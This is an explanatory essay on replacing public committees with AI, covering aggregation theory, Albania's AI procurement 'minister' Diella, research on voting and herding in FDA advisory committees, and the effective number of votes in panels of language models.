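# Replacing Committees with AI in Public Decisions: What Aggregation Theory Predicts and What Has Happened

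## What committees do and how AI takes their place

A public committee is a group of people who together make a decision for a public body or advise it on one. Examples include parole boards, benches of appeal judges, grant panels, drug advisory committees and the panels that compare bids for government contracts. These committees differ a good deal in size and power, but they all use an aggregation rule, which is a fixed method, such as majority vote or the median, for turning several people's judgments or rankings into one collective result. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied such rules since the eighteenth century, and their findings are known as aggregation theory.

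Public bodies now hand some of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) uses the Council of Europe's definition of AI: a machine-based system that infers, from the input it gets, how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". This definition covers both a formula fitted to old prison records and a chatbot. For a comparison with committees, the technology matters less than which part of the committee's work it takes over, so this section first describes that work.

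### Three jobs

A panel that awards a bridge repair contract has to judge whether a firm owns the cranes it lists, whether it will finish before winter, and what the repair should cost. Questions like these have correct answers, even if nobody on the panel knows them yet, and the panel's job is to estimate them well.

The panel also has to decide what to care about. One bid is cheaper, while another would close the road for two weeks less. The panel can't work out how much money two weeks of open road is worth by learning more about cranes. Value pluralists, who think there are several basic values and no single correct scale for trading one against another, would deny that there is a right exchange rate to find. The panel still has to settle the trade-off, but it can do so for this one bridge without writing down a general price for a week of open road.

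Finally, the panel must give reasons for its decision, and someone must answer for them. The losing firm can read the reasons, complain to a review body, and perhaps go to court. If the award turns out to be corrupt, an official may lose their job or face a harsher penalty. Accountability in this sense requires an identifiable person or body that must give reasons, can be challenged on them, and bears the consequences.

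In a real meeting, the three jobs are hard to tell apart. A member who says that a firm's safety record worries her could be predicting accidents, giving accidents more weight than her colleagues do, or putting her concern on record in case the loser appeals, and she may not know which. A committee can work with that ambiguity, but the designers of an AI system mostly can't, because they have to tell it what to predict and what to count as a good outcome. Replacing a committee with AI therefore tends to separate jobs that the committee did together.

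Aggregation theory has strong results about estimating facts and mostly discouraging ones about combining values. It has almost no results about who should be accountable for the outcome, since that is a matter of law and politics.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result concerns facts. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785, and it is the simplest of the jury theorems, results stating when a larger group, voting by majority, is more likely to be right than a smaller one. The voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and they have to meet two conditions:

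- Competence, a voter's probability of giving the correct answer, is above one half and is the same for every voter and in every case.
- Independence holds: given the facts of the case, one voter's error makes another's no more likely.

If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, the wrong face is less likely to come up more often than the right one.

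Suppose a committee has three members, each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, because any one of the three could be the member who errs. The majority is right in both cases, so its probability of being right is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, or 78.4%. With nine members, the probabilities that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine are right are 0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040, which add up to about 0.90. Adding six members who are no more accurate than the first three therefore cuts the majority's error rate from about 22% to about 10%.

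By the same arithmetic, adding members makes a majority vote less accurate when each member is right less than half the time. If each member is right 30% of the time, the majority is right 21.6% of the time on a panel of three and about 10% of the time on a panel of nine. The majority on a very large panel is almost sure to be wrong.

A panel is much more likely to do worse than a coin flip on a particular kind of case than across all its work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. Suppose that four cases in five are straightforward and each member gets them right 80% of the time, while the fifth is misleading and each member gets it right only 30% of the time. Average competence is still 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7, as before. The last column of the table shows how this affects the majority.

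| Members voting | Competence 70% in every case | Competence 30% in every case | Competence 80% in four cases of five, 30% in the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 9.9% | 80.4% |
| Very many | near 100% | near 0% | near 80% |

Correlated votes remove most of the benefit of a larger panel. A large panel gets nearly every straightforward case right and nearly every misleading one wrong, and adding members will not raise its accuracy much above 80%. Votes can be correlated even if the members have never met or spoken, because they have all read the same misleading file.

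A program that is right 85% of the time would beat any single member in the table. If the first column applies, a panel of nine would beat the program by being right 90% of the time, but if the last column applies, the program would beat a panel of any size. Comparing the program with an individual expert, which is the easiest comparison to run, therefore can't show whether it would beat a committee, and neither can knowing the experts' average competence.

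All of this assumes that there is a correct answer, such as whether the defendant committed the crime. Condorcet's theorem gives the probability that a group reaches that answer, so the probabilities in the table are meaningless without one. If the bridge panel votes five to four that keeping the road open for two weeks is worth 200,000 euros, it isn't clear what would make the four mistaken. The theorem also applies to value judgments if they have correct answers, but that is a philosophical assumption that the mathematics doesn't support.

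The theorem also leaves out deliberation, the exchange of reasons and information among members before they decide. Deliberation can raise competence, because one member may know something the rest don't. But it can also reduce independence, because members can be persuaded by a confident mistake as easily as by a fact.

### Bias and noise

Many committees produce a number instead of a yes or a no: a price, a prison term, a score out of ten. Their error then has two components. Bias is error in one direction. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of cases that should be judged alike, for instance when two assessors read the same file and come out far apart. For any set of estimates of one true value, an exact identity connects them:

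mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth, and noise is the standard deviation of the estimates around their average. Each estimate's error is its difference from the average plus the average's difference from the truth. Squaring that sum and averaging over all the estimates leaves the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. The cross term disappears because the estimates' differences from their average add up to zero.

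Suppose the bridge repair will cost 100,000 euros, and three officials estimate 104,000, 110,000 and 116,000. In thousands, their squared errors are 16, 100 and 256, with a mean of 124. The average estimate is 110, so bias² is 100. The estimates lie 6, 0 and 6 away from that average, so noise² is (36 + 0 + 36) / 3 = 24. Bias² and noise² add up to the mean squared error of 124. If the panel had used the average of the three estimates, its squared error would have been 100, because averaging removes the noise here and leaves the bias unchanged.

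A program that always returns the same output for the same input shows no scatter on a repeated file, which is a large part of its appeal. But bias and noise count equally in the identity. A program that always answers 112,000 has a squared error of 144, which is worse than picking one of the three officials at random. One that always answers 108,000 has a squared error of 64, which is better than both a random pick and the average of the three. A program may also give the same answer to the same file every time and still treat two like cases differently because of an irrelevant detail, such as how an applicant phrased a sentence. Language models that choose their words partly at random may even give different answers to the same file.

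### Four kinds of substitution

"Replacing a committee with AI" can mean at least four different things.

1. AI decides who reaches the committee. In Louisiana a risk score settles which prisoners get a parole hearing at all. The board's own procedure may stay just as it was, which is little comfort to the people it never sees.
2. AI ranks or scores cases for the committee, as with the score that orders patients for donor livers in the United Kingdom. People still decide, but they start from a number.
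3. AI gives the verdict. No group votes on the case, although a person may sign the result.
4. AI combines the views of people who still take part. Members or citizens state their opinions, and the system drafts a common statement or picks a set of positions to represent them. It takes over the aggregation rule, and perhaps the work of the chair, while the judgments remain human.

A system can be labeled advisory even though its score effectively determines the decision, because the committee almost never departs from it. In response, many laws and policies require human oversight, meaning that a person must review what an AI system proposes or be able to overturn it. Such a rule keeps a person in the procedure, but one has to check case by case whether that person exercises any judgment.

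Public bodies turn to AI for several reasons, and the kind of substitution that suits them depends on the reason. The most obvious reason is the volume of cases. Albania's Public Procurement Commission, which hears complaints about government contracts, received 886 complaints in 2023, up from 782 the year before, according to the Open Government Partnership's *IRM Results Report*, an independent review of the country's transparency reforms. The commission still cut its average decision time to ten days with the help of an online filing system, so a growing caseload doesn't by itself prove that people can't cope. Another reason is cost, as with Portugal's Court of Auditors, one of Brojka's examples, which uses AI because auditing contracts by hand takes so much staff and money.

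AI might also make procurement faster and more consistent. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised at a 2026 press conference that AI would speed up drafting specifications and evaluating offers, according to the transcript published by Albania's Council of Ministers. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed hoped that AI could use numbers where assessors now write "sufficient" or "not sufficient".

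Most procurement systems so far serve the more modest of these motives. Brojka cites a count by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 54% of AI models in public procurement supported planning before a tender opened, 31% supported the tender itself and 4% supported operational processes. These uses help with the paperwork around a committee more than they replace it. Governments make larger promises about the remaining motive, fighting corruption, and none has made a larger one than Albania's.

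### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Rama announced that his new cabinet would include an AI system, Diella, in charge of public procurement. He argued that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and would make public tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as the Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) described the task as assessing each submission independently and objectively. Under the plan as announced, Diella's verdict would replace that of the panels that evaluate bids.

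The idea has some merit. A bribed panel favours one bidder, and enlarging the panel doesn't help if the same money or threats reach all its members. A program can't take a bribe, but the people who write its specification, feed it data and maintain it can. At the announcement, the Tirana Times noted, sceptics pointed out that the government had given no details of human oversight or of safeguards against manipulation.

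Diella had started in January 2025 as a chatbot on the state's online services portal, where it helped citizens obtain official documents. Evidence of its work on tenders since the promotion is much harder to find. The Open Government Partnership's reviewers, covering the years 2023 to 2025, found that Albania's electronic procurement system did not automate the drafting of specifications or the evaluation of bids, which left "space for favoritism". They expected a new system in one to two years. In May 2026 Brojka concluded that, as far as she could establish from public information and her own enquiries, the state would buy a different AI system for procurement. She described the announcements about Diella as political communication bordering on public relations.

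Preparations have continued all the same. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to permit AI at several stages. European Movement Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026) records that, at a round table in June 2026, an official of the Public Procurement Agency included bid evaluation among the functions the new system should have. Brojka's account of the 2024 amendments covers drafting tender documents, electronic auctions, complaints and contract monitoring, but not bid evaluation, so the most important function may need a firmer legal basis. Rama told the press that experts had drafted 450 pages of technical specifications and that the World Bank had cleared them. He said Diella would gather company data from more than 40 public registries and carry out the work "quickly, accurately, and impartially", and that anyone with an objection could have the whole process reviewed by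 hand.

The latest news is from November 2026. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported that Diella had presented the government's new model of centralised purchasing in a video message, and Rama announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work beside it. In his speech, carried in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that the government is ready to start building the new electronic system and that Diella "is being prepared" to offer solutions for every link in the chain. The agency's introduction to the speech adds that decision-making will remain human. None of these accounts describes Diella evaluating a live tender. Rama announced in 2025 that AI would make the decisions, but on paper the plan is now for AI to analyse and score for human officials.

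In the same speech, Rama said the share of procedures that officials negotiated directly, without prior notice and so without competition, fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If the figures are right, this large improvement happened while people were evaluating the bids. The main organisational reform also relies on people, with a single specialised body of officials, the Central Purchasing Operator, now running tenders that ministries used to run themselves.

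Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital infrastructure and awards large contracts for it. They accuse eight people of manipulating AKSHI tenders, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*, and a court ordered house arrest for the agency's long-serving director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, describes alleged tender rigging and kickbacks, including cash in wine boxes, and reports seizure orders on more than 40 million euros in assets. Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders, and as of August 2026 none of the accused had been indicted.

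The case was still open in November. After the High Court lifted her house arrest, Karçanaj, now the agency's former director, had to report to the judicial police twice a month and could not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* of 3 November. She reported again on the 17th, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026). Between those dates, Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) described how the inquiry had widened to include a former head of the state intelligence service.

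These are allegations, and even if a court upholds them all, they would show where corruption gets in, not how well a program can compare bids. Prosecutors suspect, IntelliNews reports, that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened him with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If so, the attack was meant to keep the agency from having to answer for its decisions, by silencing a rival who would have forced it to defend its awards. An honest scoring program would have made no difference to him. Brojka also worries that a system trained on past awards will learn to favour the firms that won them corruptly and will make the results look objective.

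The Albanian president's decree appointing the government made Rama directly responsible for Diella, the AI minister, but a Facebook user quoted in the Tirana Times predicted that "the stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella."

### Four predictions

Albania's case can't yet test much of the theory because its AI system isn't making decisions yet. Other public bodies have gone further, and we can draw four predictions about them from aggregation theory and, to a lesser extent, from law.

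1. Correlated errors cancel the gain from numbers. A panel whose members share their evidence and training should do only slightly better than one of them, and this ought to hold for people and for AI models alike. If so, replacing a committee with one good program costs less accuracy than Condorcet's table suggests, and a panel of similar programs buys less. A panel that clearly outperforms its own best member would count against the prediction.

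2. One decider is more consistent than a majority. A single program applies the same procedure to each case, whereas the majority on one question may consist of different people from the majority on the next, so that its answers contradict one another although every voter is consistent (the discursive dilemma). The prediction fails if the program's answers shift with the wording of a file. And it is a prediction about consistency only; a program can be consistently wrong.

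3. A single score must fix a trade-off that a committee leaves open. With three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings meets a short list of mild fairness and consistency conditions together, which is Arrow's theorem, and designers who turn to numerical scores instead have to decide how many points each value gets. That weight then governs every case. It may be an improvement, because people can see a published weight and argue with it. But somebody has to choose it, and there may be no fact that makes the choice correct.

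4. Answerability does not pass to the machine. Nobody can dismiss a program, fine it or put it in the witness box. When AI takes over a decision, then, responsibility should either stay with an identifiable person or body, as the Albanian decree provides, or drop out of the system altogether. The way to find out which has happened is to look at a decision that went wrong and see who had to explain it, who had the power to reverse it, and who paid.

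## Drug-approval advisory committees in the United States: how groups of experts err

To judge whether AI improves on a committee, we need to know how good the committee was. Nobody knows this for most public panels, because they meet in private and no one checks their answers later. An exception is the advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. These committees debate and vote in public, the FDA publishes full transcripts, and an approved drug's later history gives some indication of whether the advice was good. Researchers have used these records to study how independently the members think.

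### Who sits on a committee and how it votes

The FDA mostly calls a committee when the evidence is hard to interpret or the drug is controversial. According to Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, nearly all the medicines committees specialise in one broad group of diseases. A committee normally has 11 members, whom the agency appoints for their expertise to four-year terms. One member represents consumers, and another, who can't vote, represents the drug industry. The FDA often invites temporary members who know the disease in question, so usually 6 to 18 people vote, and occasionally as many as 30.

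Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou describe how a meeting runs in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. Members first receive briefing books from the company and from the FDA. At the meeting, both sides present their analyses and the members question them. The members then deliberate and vote on questions the FDA has written in advance, typically whether the product works, whether it is safe, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, which is partly a value judgment.

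The votes do not bind the FDA, though it usually follows them. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* cites a 2023 finding that the agency agreed with 97% of "yes" votes and 67% of "no" votes.

### Following the earlier votes

Until 2007 the members voted aloud, one after another. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which its maker withdrew five years later, the chairman called first on a Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question" (transcript quoted in Newham and Midjord, 2021, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*). Later voters may follow the votes they have heard, which is a bigger problem for the committee than the first voter's discomfort.

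In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani and two colleagues showed how sensible people who decide in sequence can all end up wrong. Suppose a drug is as likely to deserve approval as not, and each member's own reading of the evidence is right two times in three. The first member votes according to her reading. If the second member's reading conflicts with that vote, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume he follows his own reading. If the first two both vote yes, the third member can infer that both their readings were favourable. Even if her own is against, the odds are still 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1 in favour, so she votes yes. Because she would have voted yes whatever her reading, the others can't infer it from her vote. The fourth member and everyone after him are therefore in the same position as she was, a pattern economists call a cascade.

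The first two members are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise their votes cancel out and the next two members start afresh. A correct cascade is therefore four times as likely as a mistaken one, so a long line of voters ends up wrong 20% of the time. On a panel of nine, the majority is right about 79.5% of the time if members vote in turn and 85.5% of the time if they vote independently. Adding members would push the accuracy of independent voting towards 100%, in line with the jury theorem, but the accuracy of voting in turn would stay near 80%.

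Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the idea in a 1997 laboratory experiment. Each student privately drew a ball from an urn that held either two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", or the reverse, and then announced a guess about which urn it was. The students could hear earlier guesses but couldn't see earlier draws. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

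The FDA cited this kind of research when it changed its procedure in the summer of 2007. Members now vote at the same time, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons, and explain their votes only after the count. Urfalino and Costa point out that the change also made it clearer that members were all answering the same question. Before, members who gave their reasons as they voted could alter the question slightly, which left this in doubt by the end of the round.

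After the switch, unanimous votes became much rarer. Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014, and found that 48% of the questions ended unanimously under sequential voting and 29% under simultaneous voting. This doesn't prove that members had followed one another, because competent people who read the same strong evidence ought to agree. So they fitted a statistical model to the votes. In the model, every question has a right answer, and each member receives a private and imperfect signal of it. Some members vote on that signal alone, while others, the herd types, also consider the votes already cast. Newham and Midjord used the simultaneous votes, where there was nobody to follow, to help estimate how accurate and how cautious members are on their own. They then used the exact order of yes and no in the sequential votes to estimate how many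 members are herd types.

By their estimate, a member's private signal points the wrong way about 20% of the time, and 48% of members are herd types. Only about 9% of the sequential votes were herd votes, meaning votes that would have gone the other way had the member ignored the others. The share of herd votes is much smaller than the share of herd types because earlier votes usually agree with the member's own signal, so following them doesn't change the member's vote. Temporary members were more often herd types than regular ones, 55% against 38%. This is awkward because the FDA invites many temporary members for their special knowledge, although regular members are also more accurate on average in the model.

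On a panel of twelve, 9% is about one vote per question. That will rarely overturn a majority, but it can easily make an 11–1 vote unanimous. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous outcomes from 9% to 25% when yes and no were equally likely beforehand. Chan and Markou report that the FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations, compared with 81.8% of majority recommendations. A lone dissenter who switches to the majority side may therefore change what the FDA does, even though the majority would have won anyway.

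Chan and Markou explain the effect of the same reform differently. They studied the transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and measured how widely each discussion ranged. Their software placed every word as a point in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together, and they measured the volume of the resulting cloud. By this measure, discussions ranged more widely after 2007. Once they allowed for that change, the effect of the voting rule on unanimity fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They argue that members who must vote without hearing their colleagues' votes have more reason to ask beforehand what those colleagues think.

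If they are right, Newham and Midjord's model may count some agreement formed during discussion as herding, because the model leaves discussion out. I would therefore treat the 9% as a rough figure. The word-cloud measure also has a weakness, since a discussion can cover many topics without touching the fact that matters. Both accounts still imply that a unanimous panel under the old rule contained less independent judgment than the vote count suggested.

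### Facts that only one member knows

The case for a committee rests largely on its members knowing different things. Unfortunately, groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows.

Suppose all five members of a panel know the same three arguments for a drug, and each member also knows one argument against it that no one else knows. If all eight arguments are equally strong, every member arrives inclined to vote yes, although the panel as a whole knows five arguments against the drug and only three for it. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Discussion may not reveal it, because arguments that everyone knows are more likely to come up. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any argument he or she knows, an argument known to all five comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, while an argument known to one member comes up with probability 30%. People may also hold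 back an unfamiliar point for fear of looking foolish, whereas familiar points meet with approval.

In a classic 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was the best given all the information. When every student had read everything, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate. When the experimenters divided his good points among the members so that each saw only a few, about 18% did. The students in these groups could have recovered all the information by pooling what they knew, but they mostly failed to do so.

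Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned more of the shared information than of the unshared, by two standard deviations. But these experiments are designed so that the shared information points to the wrong answer. In an ordinary meeting, what one member alone knows may well point the same way as what everyone knows, in which case leaving it unsaid does no harm.

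An FDA panel should suffer less from this than the students did, because all its members get the same briefing books. But members have different experience, such as a surgeon's knowledge of how patients actually use an implant. Chan and Markou found signs that members drew out more of each other's experience once they had to vote simultaneously. The share of questions that they put to a fellow member by name rose slightly, from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal.

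### Moving to extremes

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie showed this in 2005 with 63 citizens of Colorado. They put people from liberal Boulder into small groups together, and did the same with people from conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and each person recorded an opinion privately before and after. On all three issues the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within the groups also converged, and there was less disagreement within each city and more between the two.

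One reason for the shift is that most of the arguments members of a like-minded group can think of favour the same side, so participants heard new reasons for what they already believed and few against it. Another is that people adjust their positions to stay in good standing with the group. The shift appeared even in the anonymous answers, so participants weren't merely trying to impress their neighbours.

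This finding may not apply directly to drug panels, because Schkade and his colleagues chose groups whose members agreed politically and gave them political questions. A panel of cardiologists, statisticians and patients is more mixed, and no one has shown that FDA panels polarize in this way. But a panel can lean towards one side before discussion begins. At a symposium covered by the medical news outlet AJMC, the health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter reported that members with a financial tie to the drug's sponsor were about 10 percentage points more likely to vote for approval. Among members who sat on a sponsor's advisory board or owned a stake in the company, the rate of favourable votes rose from 50% to 85%. Members who did research for several competing companies voted no differently from those without ties.

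Public speakers at committee meetings also tend to favor approval. According to HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval*, 82% supported it and 11% opposed it. If pressure like this moves votes, it adds a bias that a larger panel doesn't remove.

Groupthink is the most famous of these failures and the one with the weakest evidence. The psychologist Irving Janis proposed in the early 1970s that close-knit groups suppress doubts to preserve their unity, and illustrated it with foreign policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He chose cases he already knew had gone badly, so it is hard to tell whether successful groups behaved differently. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the theory as a whole. Chan and Markou's finding from the FDA's transcripts hints at the opposite of groupthink. Panels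 discussed a wider range of matters when their members had sat together more often, perhaps because people speak more freely among colleagues they know.

### When talking helps

Discussion works best when a correct answer is easy to recognise once somebody states it. David Moshman and Molly Geil showed this in 1998 with a logic puzzle in which people must say which of four cards they need to turn over to check a rule. Of the students who worked alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of the groups of five or six. A member who sees the answer can usually demonstrate it to the rest. Much of an FDA panel's work is of this sort, such as spotting that a trial lost track of too many patients, but much of it involves questions whose correct answer is hard to recognise even when somebody states it.

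Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, tried to measure how much deliberation helps FDA advisory committees. Using transcripts of meetings from 2007 to 2020, they trained an algorithm on the reasons members gave for their votes, and used it to score whether each presenter's answer favored the product or counted against it. From these scores they estimated how members' beliefs changed during a meeting and when they stopped asking questions. They then simulated meetings with half the time for deliberation, or none, and found that recommendations generally became much less accurate. Questioning presenters therefore adds a good deal to what members could learn from the files. The result doesn't measure the benefit of members sharing what they know with each other, because in the model they learn only from presenters' answers and have no private knowledge.

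Canen and Iaryczower estimate that the probability of a correct recommendation was above 80% for seven of the fifteen committees and below 50% for four. Those four did exceptionally well at one half of the job, such as approving good products, and badly at the other. The paper attributes this almost entirely to how members weighed the two kinds of mistake, rather than to poor information. A committee that especially fears approving harmful drugs will reject many good ones, and will look inaccurate if both errors count equally. Newham and Midjord found a similar difference between types of member, estimating that consumer representatives needed to be 67% sure of a favourable answer before voting yes, and patient representatives 49%. Someone would have to choose this threshold for a program that replaced either kind of member.

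Chan and Markou used a more direct test, comparing drugs' later records before and after the 2007 reform. The table includes boxed warnings, the most serious safety warnings that the FDA puts on a label.

| Outcome | Voting in turn | Voting simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs that the committee recommended | 67.2% (78 of 116) | 72.1% (155 of 215) |
| Recommended and approved drugs that later left the market over safety or efficacy | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
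| Drugs without a boxed warning at approval that later received one | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) |
| Drugs with a boxed warning at approval that later received a stronger one | 22.2% (6 of 27) | 18.2% (14 of 77) |

The panels recommended slightly more drugs after the reform, so the safer results did not come from rejecting more of them. However, the later drugs had less time for problems to appear. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant. Every committee changed its procedure on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time. It is also impossible to observe how good the rejected drugs would have been. I think the reform probably helped, but the evidence does not show by how much. The result is still striking because the improvement,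 if real, came from changing how the same kind of people voted, at almost no cost.

### Questions and reasons in public

A public meeting produces a record of members' concerns as well as a vote. In one of Chan and Markou's examples, a company sought approval for the Lap-Band, a weight-loss device that surgeons place around the stomach. Its trials had followed patients for two years, and some members objected that this was too short to reveal later complications. The device went on sale, the complications often appeared after about ten years, and nearly 40% of patients had it removed. The members who objected didn't prevent this, but they had identified what the trials could not show, and anyone could read their objection in the transcript.

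The vote also pushes the agency to explain itself, at least when a decision draws enough public attention. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its committee had voted almost unanimously against it. The agency doesn't usually say why it disagrees with a negative vote, but this time its drug centre published a response to the committee's concerns (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, Congress investigated, and the manufacturer eventually withdrew it. The committee couldn't stop the approval, but its recorded objection gave others specific concerns they could press the FDA to answer.

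Sean Tunis, who has worked at both the FDA and Medicare, told the symposium that experts on Medicare's own advisory committee would voice doubts about a treatment in private, but almost none would do so at a microphone. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has argued against yes-or-no votes that overshadow the discussion, which Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* quotes him as calling "gladiator votes". But committee members mostly want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members for *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, and 87% of them gave voting the highest score for importance.

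### Fewer meetings

Even so, the FDA now uses its committees much less than it once did. By the federation's figures, it referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, and 6% of those it approved in 2021. Joseph Daval, the lawyer whose group documented the decline, told the symposium that the number of meetings had fallen from 50 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. Nobody has fully explained the decline. Daval and his colleagues complained that the agency had no clear published criteria for deciding which drugs to refer.

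In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that he would like to stop holding meetings on individual drugs. He called them redundant because the agency was now publishing the letters that explain its rejections. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that the public learns from such a letter only after the FDA has made its decision, while a meeting lets the agency seek advice beforehand. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, which relies on a count by the investment bank Jefferies, reports that the FDA held seven meetings that year and went against the committee after three of them. It had done so 16% of the time from 2020 to 2024, but seven cases are too few to establish a trend.

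Tidmarsh resigned that November, and meetings resumed on 30 April 2026, when the cancer committee considered two drugs. It had last met in July 2025 (BioSpace, *Two AstraZeneca Drugs To Be Scrutinized in First FDA Cancer Advisory Panel*). That summer, a panel unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July another panel narrowly favoured wider use of four peptides, despite little substantive evidence that they were safe or useful (Fidler 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). A week later a panel supported a melanoma drug that the FDA had twice rejected, despite continuing concerns among the agency's scientists (Gardner 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). It will take years to learn whether the panels or the sceptics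 judged these products better.

### AI tools for the agency's reviewers

Over the same period the FDA has given its staff AI tools, mainly Elsa, a large language model introduced in 2025. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes Elsa's tasks as supporting ones, such as writing and summarising reports. In December 2025 the agency announced plans for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, to assist with premarket product reviews, inspections and administration. In May 2026 it launched a new version of Elsa for all staff, including scientific reviewers, and merged more than 40 data sources into a platform named HALO. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that staff can query these data through Elsa without uploading documents by hand for each conversation. The tools are still the same kind of technology,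 but the agency now calls it "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that renamed AI across the federal government.

None of these accounts shows AI doing the committees' work. Elsa doesn't question companies in public, cast an advisory vote or publish reasons for one. Elsa also can't be the reason for the committees' decline, because referrals had already fallen to 6% four years before it existed. The FDA's own staff mostly took the committees' place, deciding without them.

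The tools could still affect a panel indirectly. FDA staff prepare one of the two briefing books that every member reads. If staff come to rely on Elsa for the book's summaries, a mistake in a summary could mislead the whole panel before the discussion starts, and simultaneous voting would not correct it.

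## Panels of language models: what their votes are worth

An office that replaces a committee with AI can send the same file to nine language models from different companies and act on the majority answer, at much less than the cost of a meeting. If the models erred independently, they would be an excellent panel according to the jury theorem. Each model can also answer without access to the others' votes, whereas FDA committee members once heard colleagues vote before casting their own.

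Most of the evidence on panels of language models comes from AI research, where models often judge other models' answers. This is far simpler than approving a drug, but researchers can compare thousands of these votes with answers that people have already given, which is rarely possible for a public committee.

### The effective number of votes

Nine votes that tend to be wrong together provide less information than nine independent ones. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would provide as much information as the panel's correlated votes. The formula for this number comes from survey statistics, where the same problem arises when a pollster interviews several people who resemble one another.

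Write down each voter's error on a question as 1 if the vote is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that every voter has the same error rate, so that all the errors have the same variance v, and that the errors of any two voters have the same correlation r. With k voters, the variance of the sum of their errors consists of k variances, each equal to v, and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. Dividing the total by k² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

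(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

For m independent voters the variance would be v / m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel of k voters has k effective votes if r is 0 and one if r is 1. For values of r in between, the number of effective votes rises towards 1 / r as the panel grows but never exceeds it.

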